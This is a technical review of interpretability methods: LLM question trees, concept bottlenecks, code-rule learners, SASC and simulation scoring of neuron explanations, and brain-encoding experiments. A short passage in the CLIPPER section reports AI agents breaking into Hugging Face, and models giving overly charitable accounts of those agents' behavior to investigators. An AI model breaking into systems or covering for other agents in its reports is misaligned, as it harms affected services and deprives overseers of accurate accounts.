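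### Accuracy with and without readable questions

*ACT* (Agentic Classification Tree), by Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), comes closest to measuring what a classifier loses by being legible. Every node starts with the same generic question, "does it belong to the positive class?", and the question writer never learns the name of the task. A model answers the question for each training text. On each side of the split, it then compares up to 50 right answers with up to 50 wrong ones and describes what distinguishes them. TextGrad uses that description and the Gini impurity to rewrite the question. After 10 or 20 rounds, the algorithm keeps the version with the lowest impurity.

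One of their tasks is to tell tuberculosis from allergic sinusitis in patients' descriptions of their symptoms. In one example, the first rewrite asked about several severe symptoms at once, including high fever, weight loss and coughing blood. The second was "Does this example show evidence of coughing up blood?" The impurity fell from 0.495 to 0.470 and then to 0.468. The last question barely separates the two diseases on its own, though it sounds like something a doctor would ask. A question that put 63% of the patients on the right side of an even split would have about the same impurity.

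The table gives accuracy in percent for trees with up to three or four questions per path. It compares them with a CART tree that tests the weights of single words and with RoBERTa after ordinary training. The first column is for GPT-4.1 Mini, and the second is the average over four small models, including GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Task | Question tree, GPT-4.1 Mini | Question tree, average | Word tree | RoBERTa |
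|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis or sinusitis | 82.3 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Spam email | 99.5 | 99.0 | 92.7 | 99.3 |
| Prompts that try to bypass safety rules | 98.8 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 99.6 |
| Bank customers who leave | 68.7 | 65.2 | 63.2 | 72.3 |
| IMDB reviews | 96.3 | 95.1 | 66.8 | 92.7 |

With GPT-4.1 Mini, the question trees average 1.6 points below RoBERTa, which seems a small loss for a classifier that people can read. On the tuberculosis task, though, they are 7.5 points below it. Averaged over the four models, the question trees do worse on that task than the word tree, whose tests have the form "nasal ≤ 0.238". When trained on all 1,994 texts instead of 600, the word tree reached 85.5% and a deeper question tree with GPT-4.1 Mini reached 81.4%.

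The tree and RoBERTa differ in both the underlying model and the use of readable questions. GPT-4.1 Mini is far larger than RoBERTa and had probably already learned a lot about film reviews, so the tree's lead on IMDB doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by requiring readable questions. A cleaner test would compare the tree with GPT-4.1 Mini trained directly on the same labels, without written questions. The closest comparison in the paper is with an optimized few-shot prompt for the same model, which scored only 64.5% on tuberculosis, lower than the tree.

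Trees also scored higher with larger models. On the tuberculosis task, trees of depth 3 scored 67.2% with GPT-4.1 Nano, 76.2% with Mini and 81.8% with the full GPT-4.1. The model both writes and answers the questions, so the gain could come from better questions or better answers.

### Errors along a path

A tree's legibility depends on the model answering its questions correctly. If a model answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it answers all three questions on a path correctly 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time, and this rate falls as paths get longer.

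| Questions on the path | Each answer right 95% of the time | Each answer right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3, typical of ACT | 86% | 97% |
| 9, about the average for Tree Prompting with GPT-J | 63% | 91% |
| 18, the depth limit in GPTree | 40% | 83% |

Taking a wrong branch doesn't always change the label. If half of the misrouted texts reach a leaf with the same label as the correct leaf, a three-question tree still returns the intended label 93% of the time. But in 14% of cases, the path contains at least one false statement about the text, which matters to a patient who wants to contest a decision by checking its steps.

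Systematic errors are harder to notice, because CART fits the tree to the model's answers rather than to the true ones. If the model answers "yes" to "coughing up blood" for any patient with a cough, the leaf below that answer takes the most common label among all coughing patients. The leaf may still be accurate, even though many of those patients aren't coughing up blood. Switching to a model that answers the question correctly could even lower the accuracy. Morris and colleagues found that trees work best when the same model builds them and answers the prompts.

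Xiong and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that similar questions worded differently can get different answers, and that the model may invent an answer when a founder's profile doesn't contain one. Grari and colleagues checked the symptoms in their tree's questions against medical sources and found that five of seven matched. But Grari's, Morris's and Xiong's groups don't report how often the model answered the questions at the nodes correctly, although a person could estimate this for one node by answering its question for a hundred texts.

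Trees may also reduce errors, because they replace one complicated prompt with several simple ones. Wang and colleagues observed that models make more things up as instructions become more complex, for instance when a prompt has several conditional clauses. Suppose a model follows a rule with three conditions correctly 80% of the time when the whole rule is in one prompt. Three separate questions do better if the model gets each one right more than 92.8% of the time, since 0.928³ is about 0.80. The tree would be right about 86% of the time at 95% accuracy per question, but only 73% of the time at 90%.

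### Questions that add up instead of branching

If a classifier combines the answers in a weighted sum, a wrong answer changes the total a little instead of sending the text down the wrong branch. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) build such a classifier in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, using a logistic regression on the answers to about five yes-or-no questions. The language model answers every question for every text. With five questions, each answered correctly 95% of the time, at least one answer is wrong 23% of the time. That is more often than on a tree path of three questions, but each mistake affects the result less. An uncertain answer can also enter the sum as 0.5. For a photo of a dog in rainbow-colored wings, the model gave 0.5 to "Does this image show vibrant feathers?", whereas a tree would have had to follow one branch.

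The method searches for questions by repeatedly dropping one from the set, showing a language model a summary of half the data and asking for a replacement. If the labels of the other half are more probable with the new question than with the old one, the method always accepts the new question. If they are only a fifth as probable, it accepts the new question 20% of the time, so the search can move on from a set that is good but not the best. Feng and colleagues prove that, given enough data and under some technical conditions, the method settles on the best set of questions even if the language model's suggestions are inconsistent.

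They also tested whether the method could recover known questions, by generating labels for real hospital notes from five questions about alcohol, smoking, drugs, unemployment and retirement. With 400 notes, the method predicted as well as a model given the true questions. On photos of related bird species, it scored 68.0%, against 66.4% for a fine-tuned image network, with overlapping margins of error. Using readable questions did not measurably lower the score there, partly because the network overfitted the small bird datasets.

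A less artificial test was to predict which heart-failure patients would return to the hospital. Adding four questions about doctors' notes to an existing model raised its AUC from 0.60 to 0.64. With only 500 test patients, the margin of error around 0.64 ran from 0.58 to 0.70, so the gain may be due to chance. Four clinicians rated the questions' relevance from 1 to 3. This method's questions averaged 2.5, and no other method's averaged more than 2.1.

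### Rules that a computer runs

Rules written as code have no answering errors to compound. CLIPPER, the system in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, asks a coding model for one rule at a time and runs the rules as ordinary Python. It gives each rule a weight of

α = ½ ln(p/q),

where p is the total weight of the positive examples the rule covers and q is that of the negative ones (a small constant in the full formula prevents division by zero). A rule with p = 0.20 and q = 0.05 gets α = 0.69. CLIPPER then halves the weight of the positive examples that the rule covers and doubles that of the negative ones, so the next rule concentrates on what the earlier ones got wrong. The final label depends on the sum of the weights of the rules that apply, plus a default. The typical rule set has between 4.5 and 13.5 rules.

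CLIPPER takes its loop from SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999, so comparing the two can isolate what the language model contributes. When both systems saw 100 examples per round from a training set of 1,200, CLIPPER's error on tabular data averaged 22.5% and SLIPPER's 23.4%. Replacing column and class names with meaningless codes raised CLIPPER's error, which suggests that its advantage comes from background knowledge. SLIPPER caught up when it could search the whole training set and that set had more than about 500 examples. It fell behind again at most training-set sizes when CLIPPER received a list of the best single conditions.

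CLIPPER beat SLIPPER by larger margins on five text datasets for spam and sentiment. Its text rules can be character patterns, such as one that finds a high creatinine value in a patient's note to help decide which medical calculator the doctor needs.

The paper also gives a practical reason for avoiding a model at prediction time. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Investigators at METR, which evaluates AI systems, sorted the agents' messages with simple text patterns that they had developed with AI help. They didn't have models sort the messages directly because METR had seen models give overly charitable accounts of the agents' behavior.

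## SASC: explaining text modules and testing the explanation on synthetic text

The methods so far explain existing labels. If the labels come from a program that a researcher can still run, the researcher can also write new texts and see how the program responds. SASC, short for "Summarize and Score", tests its explanations this way. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, use it to explain text modules, which are anything that takes a text and returns a number, such as a neuron in a language model or a model of a brain region. SASC only needs to run the module, and it returns a short phrase describing the texts that produce the strongest response.

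### One score, worked through

SASC takes the three-word sequences in a collection of texts, runs each through the module and lists the 50 with the strongest responses. A language model, GPT-3 in the main experiments, reads a random 30 of these and proposes five explanations. For each explanation, GPT-3 then writes ten sentences that fit it and ten unrelated ones. The score is

(average response to the fitting sentences − average response to the unrelated ones) / σ,

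where σ is the standard deviation of the module's responses across the collection. SASC returns the explanation with the highest score.

Suppose a neuron responds to storms of every kind, and σ is 0.4. The responses in the table are invented.

| Explanation | Fitting sentences | Unrelated sentences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "storms" | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.5σ |
| "the weather" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0σ |
| "snowstorms" | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.5σ |

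"The weather" scores lower because many of its sentences are about sunshine, which doesn't excite the neuron. But "snowstorms" scores as high as "storms", since every sentence about a snowstorm excites the neuron and none of the test sentences is about rain or wind. The score penalizes explanations that are too broad but not those that are too narrow. SASC relies on its first step to prevent narrow explanations, because the 30 sequences would probably include some about rain.

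### Modules with a known meaning

To test whether SASC could recover a known explanation, Singh and colleagues built 54 modules from datasets that each had a known description, such as "related to math". Each module returns a higher number the closer a text's embedding is to the embedding of the module's description. They then judged by hand whether SASC's explanation meant essentially the same as that description.

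They also made the task harder in two ways. In one version, the three-word sequences came from a different, randomly chosen dataset. In the other, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 3σ to the responses that SASC used to pick the top sequences. The table compares SASC with a baseline that summarizes the top sequences and skips the scoring.

| Setting | SASC | Without scoring |
|---|---|---|
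| Sequences from the module's own dataset | 88% | 75% |
| Sequences from another dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Noisy responses | 68% | 46% |

Scoring helped most in the noisy setting, where it added 22 points. The noise affected only the choice of sequences, so scoring on the synthetic sentences could still identify a bad explanation. Two older methods did far worse in the first setting. One, which uses the module's gradients to build texts that strongly activate it, recovered 9% of the descriptions, and the other, a topic model, recovered 11%.

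Many of the wrong explanations were close to correct. For a module about derogatory text, SASC returned "negative language and criticism". For one about ungrammatical text, it returned only "language", perhaps because three words are often too few to show a grammatical mistake. Explanations with higher scores were more often correct, so the score is some guide to which ones to trust.

These modules suit SASC unusually well, though, because each one responds to a single idea that fits in a short phrase. Singh and colleagues list this as the method's main assumption. Modules in a real network can respond to several unrelated things. They can also respond to a word's position in a sequence, which short sequences can't reveal.

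### Modules inside BERT

They next explained 1,500 modules in BERT, a language model from 2018. The modules were "transformer factors", patterns in BERT's internal activity that an earlier study had extracted with a method related to sparse autoencoders. That study included explanations written by people, 31 of which could be compared directly with SASC's. SASC's explanation scored higher 61% of the time, and SASC's explanations averaged 1.6σ, against 1.0σ for the human ones.

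SASC's 61% win rate is fairly weak evidence that its explanations are better than the human ones. It won 19 of 31 comparisons, and it would win at least that many about one time in seven if the two were equally good. SASC also had an advantage because it had picked each of its explanations from five candidates using the same kind of score. Some of the human explanations, such as "repetitive structure detector", describe a pattern that is hard to turn into test sentences, so a person could have been right about the factor and still scored badly.

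SASC's scores fell in BERT's later layers, where modules probably respond to more abstract properties. Singh and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the factors for each of three tasks and read the explanations of the 25 factors with the largest weights. They judged 96% of the explanations relevant for sorting news headlines, 44% for film reviews and 35% for emotions in tweets. The low figures could mean that the explanations were wrong or that the classifier used factors with no obvious connection to the task. They judged relevance generously, counting "people, places, or things related to japan" as relevant to news.

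### Scoring by simulation

At about the same time, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tested explanations without writing new texts. GPT-4 reads texts along with a neuron's activation on each token and writes an explanation. GPT-4 then simulates the neuron, using only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

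For the sentence "We met Wednesday and left Thursday" and the explanation "days of the week", the simulator might predict an activation of 10 for both days and 0 for the other four words. If the neuron's true activation is 9 on "Wednesday" and 0 everywhere else, the correlation between the predicted and true activations is 0.63.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised the explanation based on how the neuron responded to them.

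OpenAI also acknowledged that an explanation covers only what activates a neuron, not how its activation affects the rest of the model. A neuron that fires on periods could be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences.

### When does the neuron fire?

An explanation of a neuron is also a classifier, because it implies which texts will make the neuron fire. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the OpenAI explanations this way. The researchers sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and put them in sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for texts that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered what had triggered it.

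Precision averaged 0.64, so the neurons didn't fire on about a third of the phrases their explanations covered. Recall averaged 0.50, so the explanations missed half of what activated the neurons. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with neurons at random. The table lists some of the errors.

| Explanation | Fires on | Doesn't fire on | Also fires in a sentence about |
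|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | Wednesday | Thursday | Philadelphia |
| Four-digit years | 1959 | 2003 | revamping a website |
| Reflexive pronouns | themselves | herself | a doorknob |
| Names of mathematicians, scientists and artists | Einstein | Stephen Hawking | a software engineer |

Huang and colleagues attribute the high simulation scores to the test texts. Each score used only ten texts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if a random text mentions 2001. If one text in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

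SASC would usually catch this mistake, because about half of its fitting sentences would mention 2001. But it would miss the opposite mistake, which simulation would probably catch.

| Neuron fires on | Explanation | Precision | Recall | SASC score | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 only | "the years 2000 and 2001" | 50% | 100% | about half the maximum | almost always perfect |
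| 2000 and 2001 | "the year 2000" | 100% | 50% | the maximum | low, if the top texts mention both years |

Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score, so a researcher can't use the simulation score to pick the best explanations from that group. The simulation score may still be useful, since all 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation.

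Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses each neuron for the concept in its explanation. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, setting it to its value in "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, changing the neurons with the highest-scoring explanations had about as much effect as changing random ones. Changing neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, but no single neuron was enough to change an answer. SASC's test can't show whether a model uses a module for the concept in its explanation, because it measures what activates the module, not how the module's output affects the model.

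They also blame the wording of the explanations. Over 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. They suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead, as CLIPPER does.

Huang and colleagues hold explanations to a stricter standard than Bills and colleagues claimed for them. They count any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI said only that a score of 0.8 means the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activations. The stricter standard would lower the recall of an explanation that is right only about the strong activations, but it can't explain the low precision, because the neuron for days of the week didn't fire on "Thursday" at all.

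Another response, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), was to change the test. Later work adopted the paper's scores, including detection, in which a language model applies a feature's explanation to texts that do and don't activate the feature, much as HypotheSAEs checks its names. EleutherAI, the research group behind the paper, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

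### Agents that test their own explanations

SASC proposes explanations once and does not revise them. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the test in a loop run by GPT-5. GPT-5 starts with four explanations of an autoencoder feature and writes a text that should activate the feature if an explanation is right. Depending on the result, it accepts, rejects or rewrites the explanation, or tries another text. For one feature, Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of features, gave the explanation "English negative contractions using 'n't'". GPT-5 tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the explanation to "can't".

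Han and colleagues compared SAGE's explanations with Neuronpedia's on three models, at four layers of each. Generative accuracy, which measures whether texts written from an explanation activate the feature, averaged 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia. Predictive accuracy, which measures how well the explanation predicts activations on held-out texts, averaged 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. The generative gain is larger, but SAGE's loop runs that kind of test itself, and the test, like SASC's, doesn't penalize narrow explanations. The predictive gain is therefore stronger evidence that SAGE's explanations are better, but it is small, and each layer's figure comes from only ten features.

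*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tests each explanation on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't. The controls are a harder test than SASC's unrelated sentences because they resemble the texts that should activate the feature. The system ranks explanations by seven measures, including detection and Cohen's d, which is like SASC's score except that it divides by the spread within the two sets of texts. If two explanations do about equally well, the system reports both, as it did for a feature that seemed to respond to code and equations but also to terms from medical research.

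In one example, the first explanation of a feature was about understanding technology and troubleshooting. The revised version added that the texts were in informal French.

The overall results are less convincing. The system compared one initial explanation with up to four revisions and counted how often any revision ranked first. A revision ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if all five explanations were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the figure was 64%, so the initial explanation ranked first more often than it would by chance. A fairer test would compare the initial explanation with only the final revision, on texts that the agent hadn't used.

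Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found no consistent benefit from letting an agent run its own experiments. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, explained the parts of a model that work together on a task, such as finding the right name to complete a sentence. It averaged 14 tool calls per part. On six tasks that researchers had already analyzed, its explanations matched the published ones about as well as explanations generated from a single prompt containing a fixed set of experimental results.

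The published explanations were also a flawed standard for grading answers. One paper had described an attention head, a component that selects which earlier words to use, as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, and the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them. Claude also seemed to have memorized the published findings on at least one task, so a correct answer may come from its training rather than from the experiments, as with HypoGeniC's hypotheses about fake reviews.

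### Models that describe their own features

These methods all run many texts through a model to explain one feature. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, instead train a language model to describe a feature directly. They insert the feature's vector into the model's input in place of a word and train the model to output Neuronpedia's explanation. The table shows simulation scores, multiplied by 100, for explanations of held-out Llama-3.1-8B features. The last column is for the model's full internal activity, which wasn't part of the training.

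| Source of the explanation | Features | Full activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Explanation of the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Neuronpedia's own explanations | 43.3 | – |

Llama also learned from little data, reaching 80% of its final simulation score on held-out features with 0.8% of the training features, compared with 24% for Qwen. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own internals. But Llama-3-8B, a separate model, did almost as well as Llama-3.1-8B, so performance may depend on how similar the two models' internal activity is, a correlation Li and colleagues also report.

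These scores come from a simulator, so they have the weaknesses that Huang and colleagues identified. Another of Li's experiments avoids the problem because the researchers could measure what the explainer was predicting. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint, and the explainer had to predict how the answer would change without the hint. After training, Qwen's predictions of its own behavior were exactly right 83.4% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of Qwen's behavior were exactly right 58.1% of the time. Without training, Qwen was right 8.9% of the time. Li and colleagues still advise checking such self-descriptions with direct experiments when the stakes are high.

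### Naming the labels of an undocumented classifier

A classifier that returns only "0" or "1" provides much less information than a neuron's activations. In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to work out what such labels mean. A language model writes sentences around words from WordNet, a dictionary organized by meaning, and the classifier labels them. For each sentence, the method adds random noise to its embedding, turns the result back into text and measures how much noise it can add before the label changes. It keeps sentences that have stable labels, are typical of their label and are unlike the others. A language model then suggests names for the label, and another model checks how many of the kept sentences imply each name.

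Du and colleagues report an average label consistency of 92.24% over five classifiers, meaning that new sentences generated near the kept ones usually got the same label. Label consistency doesn't measure whether the names are right, and the names varied in quality.

| True label | Inferred names |
|---|---|
| Joy | joy, cheerfulness |
| Very negative review | theft, fraud |
| Spam | irrationality, trustlessness |
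| Not spam | brightness, cleanliness |
| Prompt that tries to bypass safety rules | fulfillment, prerequisites |

Readers would be unlikely to guess from "fulfillment, prerequisites" that the classifier detects attempts to bypass safety rules, even though the consistency for that label was 84%. Part of the problem may be that the starting sentences were written around dictionary words. Such sentences seldom look like spam or a jailbreak prompt, so the ones that received those labels may have been unusual mistakes by the classifier. Du and colleagues added a collection of harmful sentences to help with this.

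They also examined a classifier on Hugging Face that had no documentation. The sentences it labeled 0 were mostly negative, such as one about a company's "nasty" new policy, and those it labeled 1 were mostly positive. The classifier plausibly detects sentiment, but there was no known answer to check this against.

The method never tests a name on the classifier itself, but SASC's synthetic test could. A language model would write ten sentences that fit "irrationality" and ten that don't, and the score would be the difference between the percentages of each set that the classifier labels as spam. If the classifier labeled three of the first ten and two of the second ten as spam, the score would be only ten percentage points, and an investigator would know to look for a better name.

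## Explanations of brain responses tested with new scans

SASC can explain a model of a brain region, but it tests the explanation on the model, not the brain. If the model is wrong about the person, a wrong explanation can still pass the test. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, also tested explanations on the brain. They had a language model write stories to fit each explanation, then scanned the same people again as they read the stories.

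### Voxels and encoding models

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow and oxygen, which change where brain cells are active. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records one number for each. In this study, voxels were 2.6 millimeters wide, and the scanner recorded about 100,000 of them per person every two seconds. The signal peaks about six seconds after the event that caused it, and heartbeats and head movements add noise.

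An encoding model predicts a voxel's response from the text a person hears. Antonello and colleagues ran transcripts of podcast stories through a language model and recorded its internal activity at each word, which is a list of thousands of numbers. They matched these lists to the times of the scans and fitted a separate linear regression for every voxel:

r̂(t) = w₁·z(t − 1) + w₂·z(t − 2) + w₃·z(t − 3) + w₄·z(t − 4).

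In this equation, t is the scan number, z(t) is the language model's activity for the words heard around scan t, and the w's are the voxel's weights. The four delays, from two to eight seconds, let the regression estimate how slowly the blood responds. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting.

Three people each listened to about 20 hours of stories, which gave roughly 33,000 scans. The researchers scored each model by correlating its predictions with the measured responses to stories left out of its training. The correlation averaged 0.13 across voxels, compared with 0.03 for a model that used only the rate of the words, and it exceeded 0.7 in many voxels. Other studies scan more people for less time. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* used 304 listeners, who heard 26 minutes of stories on average.

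### What held-out prediction can't settle

A good score shows that the language model's activity contains information the voxel responds to. It doesn't show which of the thousands of features carry that information, as *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) points out. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) warns that stories have so much regular structure, and language models so many features, that a positive score is easy to overinterpret.

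Suppose a voxel responds only to place names, and the people in the podcasts name places when, and only when, they talk about travel. A model with a weight of 1 on place names, another with a weight of 1 on travel, and a third with 0.5 on each will make the same predictions for every podcast, so testing on more held-out podcasts won't tell the models apart. A paragraph that lists cities without mentioning travel will, because the three models predict responses of 1, 0 and 0.5 to it.

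### Writing a story for a voxel

Antonello and colleagues chose 500 well-predicted voxels in each person and ran SASC on the voxels' encoding models, with GPT-4 as the language model. For some voxels in the visual system, SASC produced the phrase "food preparation".

The researchers couldn't test 1,500 phrases in a scanner, so they looked for the most reliable ones. Each voxel had two encoding models, one built from the language model LLaMA and the other from OPT. A voxel's stability score is the correlation between the two encoding models' predictions for all the short word sequences in the stories. The researchers picked 17 voxels with varied explanations from each person's 40 highest-scoring voxels, for a total of 51.

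GPT-4 then wrote stories of 17 paragraphs, with each paragraph about a different explanation. Its prompt also listed some of the phrases that had produced the strongest predictions. The three people returned and read the stories on a screen at about the speed of conversation. One of them, S02, read six stories, and the other two read two each.

A voxel's driving score is its average response during its own paragraph minus a baseline, its average response during the other 16 paragraphs, which are about other topics. If a voxel explained by "locations" also responds to the paragraph about "directions", the baseline rises and the score falls, even though the explanation may be right.

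### Which of the 51 explanations held up

The response rose above the baseline in 41 of the 51 voxels, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations of the voxel's signal and was significant in each person (p = 0.020, p < 0.00001 and p = 0.009). Some of the variation between people is unrelated to the explanations, because S01 moved more in the scanner than the others and S02 read three times as many stories.

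The increase was a fifth of a standard deviation, but no story could have produced a very large one. Antonello and colleagues estimated that S02's voxels could reach at most 0.53 to 0.83 on average, depending on how they treated extreme predictions. The measured average was 0.26, a third to a half of that. The estimate is rough, since the "birthdays" voxel scored 0.26, above its estimated maximum of 0.21.

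The table lists eight of S02's 17 explanations, with the driving score predicted by the encoding model and the score measured in the scanner, both in standard deviations.

| Explanation | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 3.43 | 0.79 |
| Food preparation | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| Communication | 1.33 | 0.51 |
| Locations | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| Death | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Hair and clothing | 1.30 | −0.10 |
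| Emotion | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Surprise | 1.38 | −0.14 |

The three explanations that failed were "hair and clothing", "emotion" and "surprise". The encoding model predicted a strong response for two of them, so those two would have passed a synthetic test on the model alone. The model overestimated all 17 scores. Its predictions ranked S02's voxels fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and measured scores, but a similar comparison across all three people gave an average correlation of only 0.19.

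The researchers checked whether GPT-4 had written bad paragraphs. The paragraphs matched their explanations closely, and how closely they matched had almost no relation to the driving score, so the researchers concluded that the problem lay mostly in the encoding models. Voxels with higher stability scores responded more strongly, which makes the score an easy way to choose what to scan. But both models behind that score learned from the same scans of the same podcasts, so they can make the same mistake.

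The extra phrases in GPT-4's prompt also seem to have contributed to the successes. The stories raised the response of the targeted voxels by 0.19 standard deviations, and that of other voxels with the same explanation by 0.14. Antonello and colleagues think the difference arises because the extra phrases were more specific than the explanation. If so, about a quarter of the effect on the targeted voxels came from details that the explanation leaves out.

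### Known regions and their neighbors

The method also works on whole brain regions, using the average prediction for all the voxels in a region. The researchers tested eight regions that they had located with separate scans. In S02, all eight responded more to their own paragraphs than to the baseline, which was the other paragraphs in the experiment. Some of the explanations agreed with earlier research, such as "body parts" for the extrastriate body area. The explanation for the occipital face area, "personal growth and reflection", was stranger. Its paragraphs raised the response above the baseline, but a paragraph about faces might have raised it more.

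Three of the regions respond to places, and stories written for any one of them also activated the other two. The researchers therefore searched for explanations that would activate one region and suppress the other two, and told GPT-4 what to leave out. For the retrosplenial cortex, "travel and location names" became "location names". Podcasts rarely mention one of these topics without the other.

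| Region | Explanation meant to single it out | S02 | S03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrosplenial cortex | Location names | worked | worked |
| Parahippocampal place area | Unappetizing foods | worked | worked |
| Occipital place area | Spatial positioning and directions | drove all three regions | worked |

The table gives S02's explanations. S02 and S03 shared four of their six explanations for these regions. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*, which announced the paper's acceptance in *Nature Neuroscience*, says the method "teased the three apart", but this is true of S03 and not of S02.

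"Unappetizing foods" is an odd description of a region that responds to scenes. Like a D5 hypothesis, it describes a difference between groups, so it may distinguish this region well from its two neighbors without being a good summary of what the region does.

Antonello and colleagues next looked for unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex of S02 and S03. They covered it with more than 500 small circular candidates per person, kept the ones with stable explanations, and tested four recurring topics: one person noticing another ("the guard spotted us"), words that signal dialogue, clock times and measurements. In S02, 47 of 73 candidates responded significantly, but in S03 only 21 of 128 did. S02's 582 candidates averaged 1,019 voxels each. Together that is about six times the voxels in the whole scan, so the candidates must have overlapped heavily, and the 47 represent far fewer than 47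 separate discoveries. Regions for the same topic lay in similar places in both people, which is probably better evidence than the counts.

They also used the method to argue that the five parts of the brain's "language network" do the same job, as many researchers believe. No story drove one part while suppressing the average of the others. This result supports the claim only if the method would have detected a real difference. But it can miss differences, as it did with the occipital place area in S02.

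### QA-Emb, a model made of questions

Generative causal testing starts with an opaque model and explains it afterwards. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) built a model, QA-Emb, that is readable from the start. Each feature is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the input mention time?" For every moment in a story, small language models read the last ten words and answer each question with 1 or 0. A linear regression then predicts the scan from the answers.

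If a voxel has weights of 0.3 for mentioning time, 0.1 for mentioning a place and −0.2 for mentioning food, its predicted response to "we got to Boston at nine" is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Readers can trace this prediction to the sentence's mentions of a time and a place.

GPT-4 wrote 674 questions from six prompts. Some prompts called for knowledge of neuroscience, and others included explanations from SASC or examples from the stories. On the same three people's podcast scans, QA-Emb reached an average correlation of 0.116, which was 5% better than features from BERT and 7% worse than the best features from LLaMA. Benara and colleagues report a 26% gain over Eng1000, an older readable model whose 985 features record how often words appear near each other. But another table in the paper gives 0.114 for QA-Emb and 0.097 for Eng1000, a gain of about 18%.

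A statistical filter then shortened the list of questions. In S03, a model with 29 questions scored 0.122, while all of Eng1000 scored 0.118. Some of the weights agreed with earlier findings. For example, the question "Is the sentence grammatically complex?" had high weights in the language network, which other researchers locate by comparing responses to sentences with responses to made-up words.

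The readable model depends on correct answers to its questions. Benara and colleagues tested the answering models on 54 datasets with yes-or-no labels. Average accuracy was fairly high, but it was close to chance on "Is the input about math research?" because the texts that should have received a "no" came from other fields full of numbers and notation. They argue that the questions about stories are easier and the snippets much shorter. That is plausible, but the test used different questions and texts, so it doesn't measure how often the answers about the stories were right.

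The prediction score can't show whether the model's individual answers are correct. To save money, Benara and colleagues trained one small model to answer all 674 questions at once. Its answers matched the original model's 88.5% of the time, and the average correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. So more than one answer in ten can change with almost no effect on the score, partly because each prediction combines many questions and snippets. The regression also adapts to the model's consistent mistakes, as the decision trees did.

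### Thirty-five questions and a new scan

A year later, the same group started from 606 questions and kept the 35 that a selection procedure chose most consistently (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*). The 35-question model beat LLaMA's features by an average of 12%, whereas QA-Emb had performed worse than them. The average included five people whose scans were not used to choose the questions. With only about 75 minutes of stories per person, the model's lead over the best alternative grew to 43%, as expected for a model with so few features to fit.

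The 35 questions also worked on electrode recordings from nine people who had listened to a podcast. Electrodes measure brain activity directly and much faster than fMRI does. Together with features of the sound, the questions predicted the electrode signal about as well as the internal activity of GPT-2 XL did.

Twelve researchers rated how important they expected each question to be. Their ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the questions' actual predictive value (p = 0.071). For example, they underrated the question of whether a text contains technical terms.

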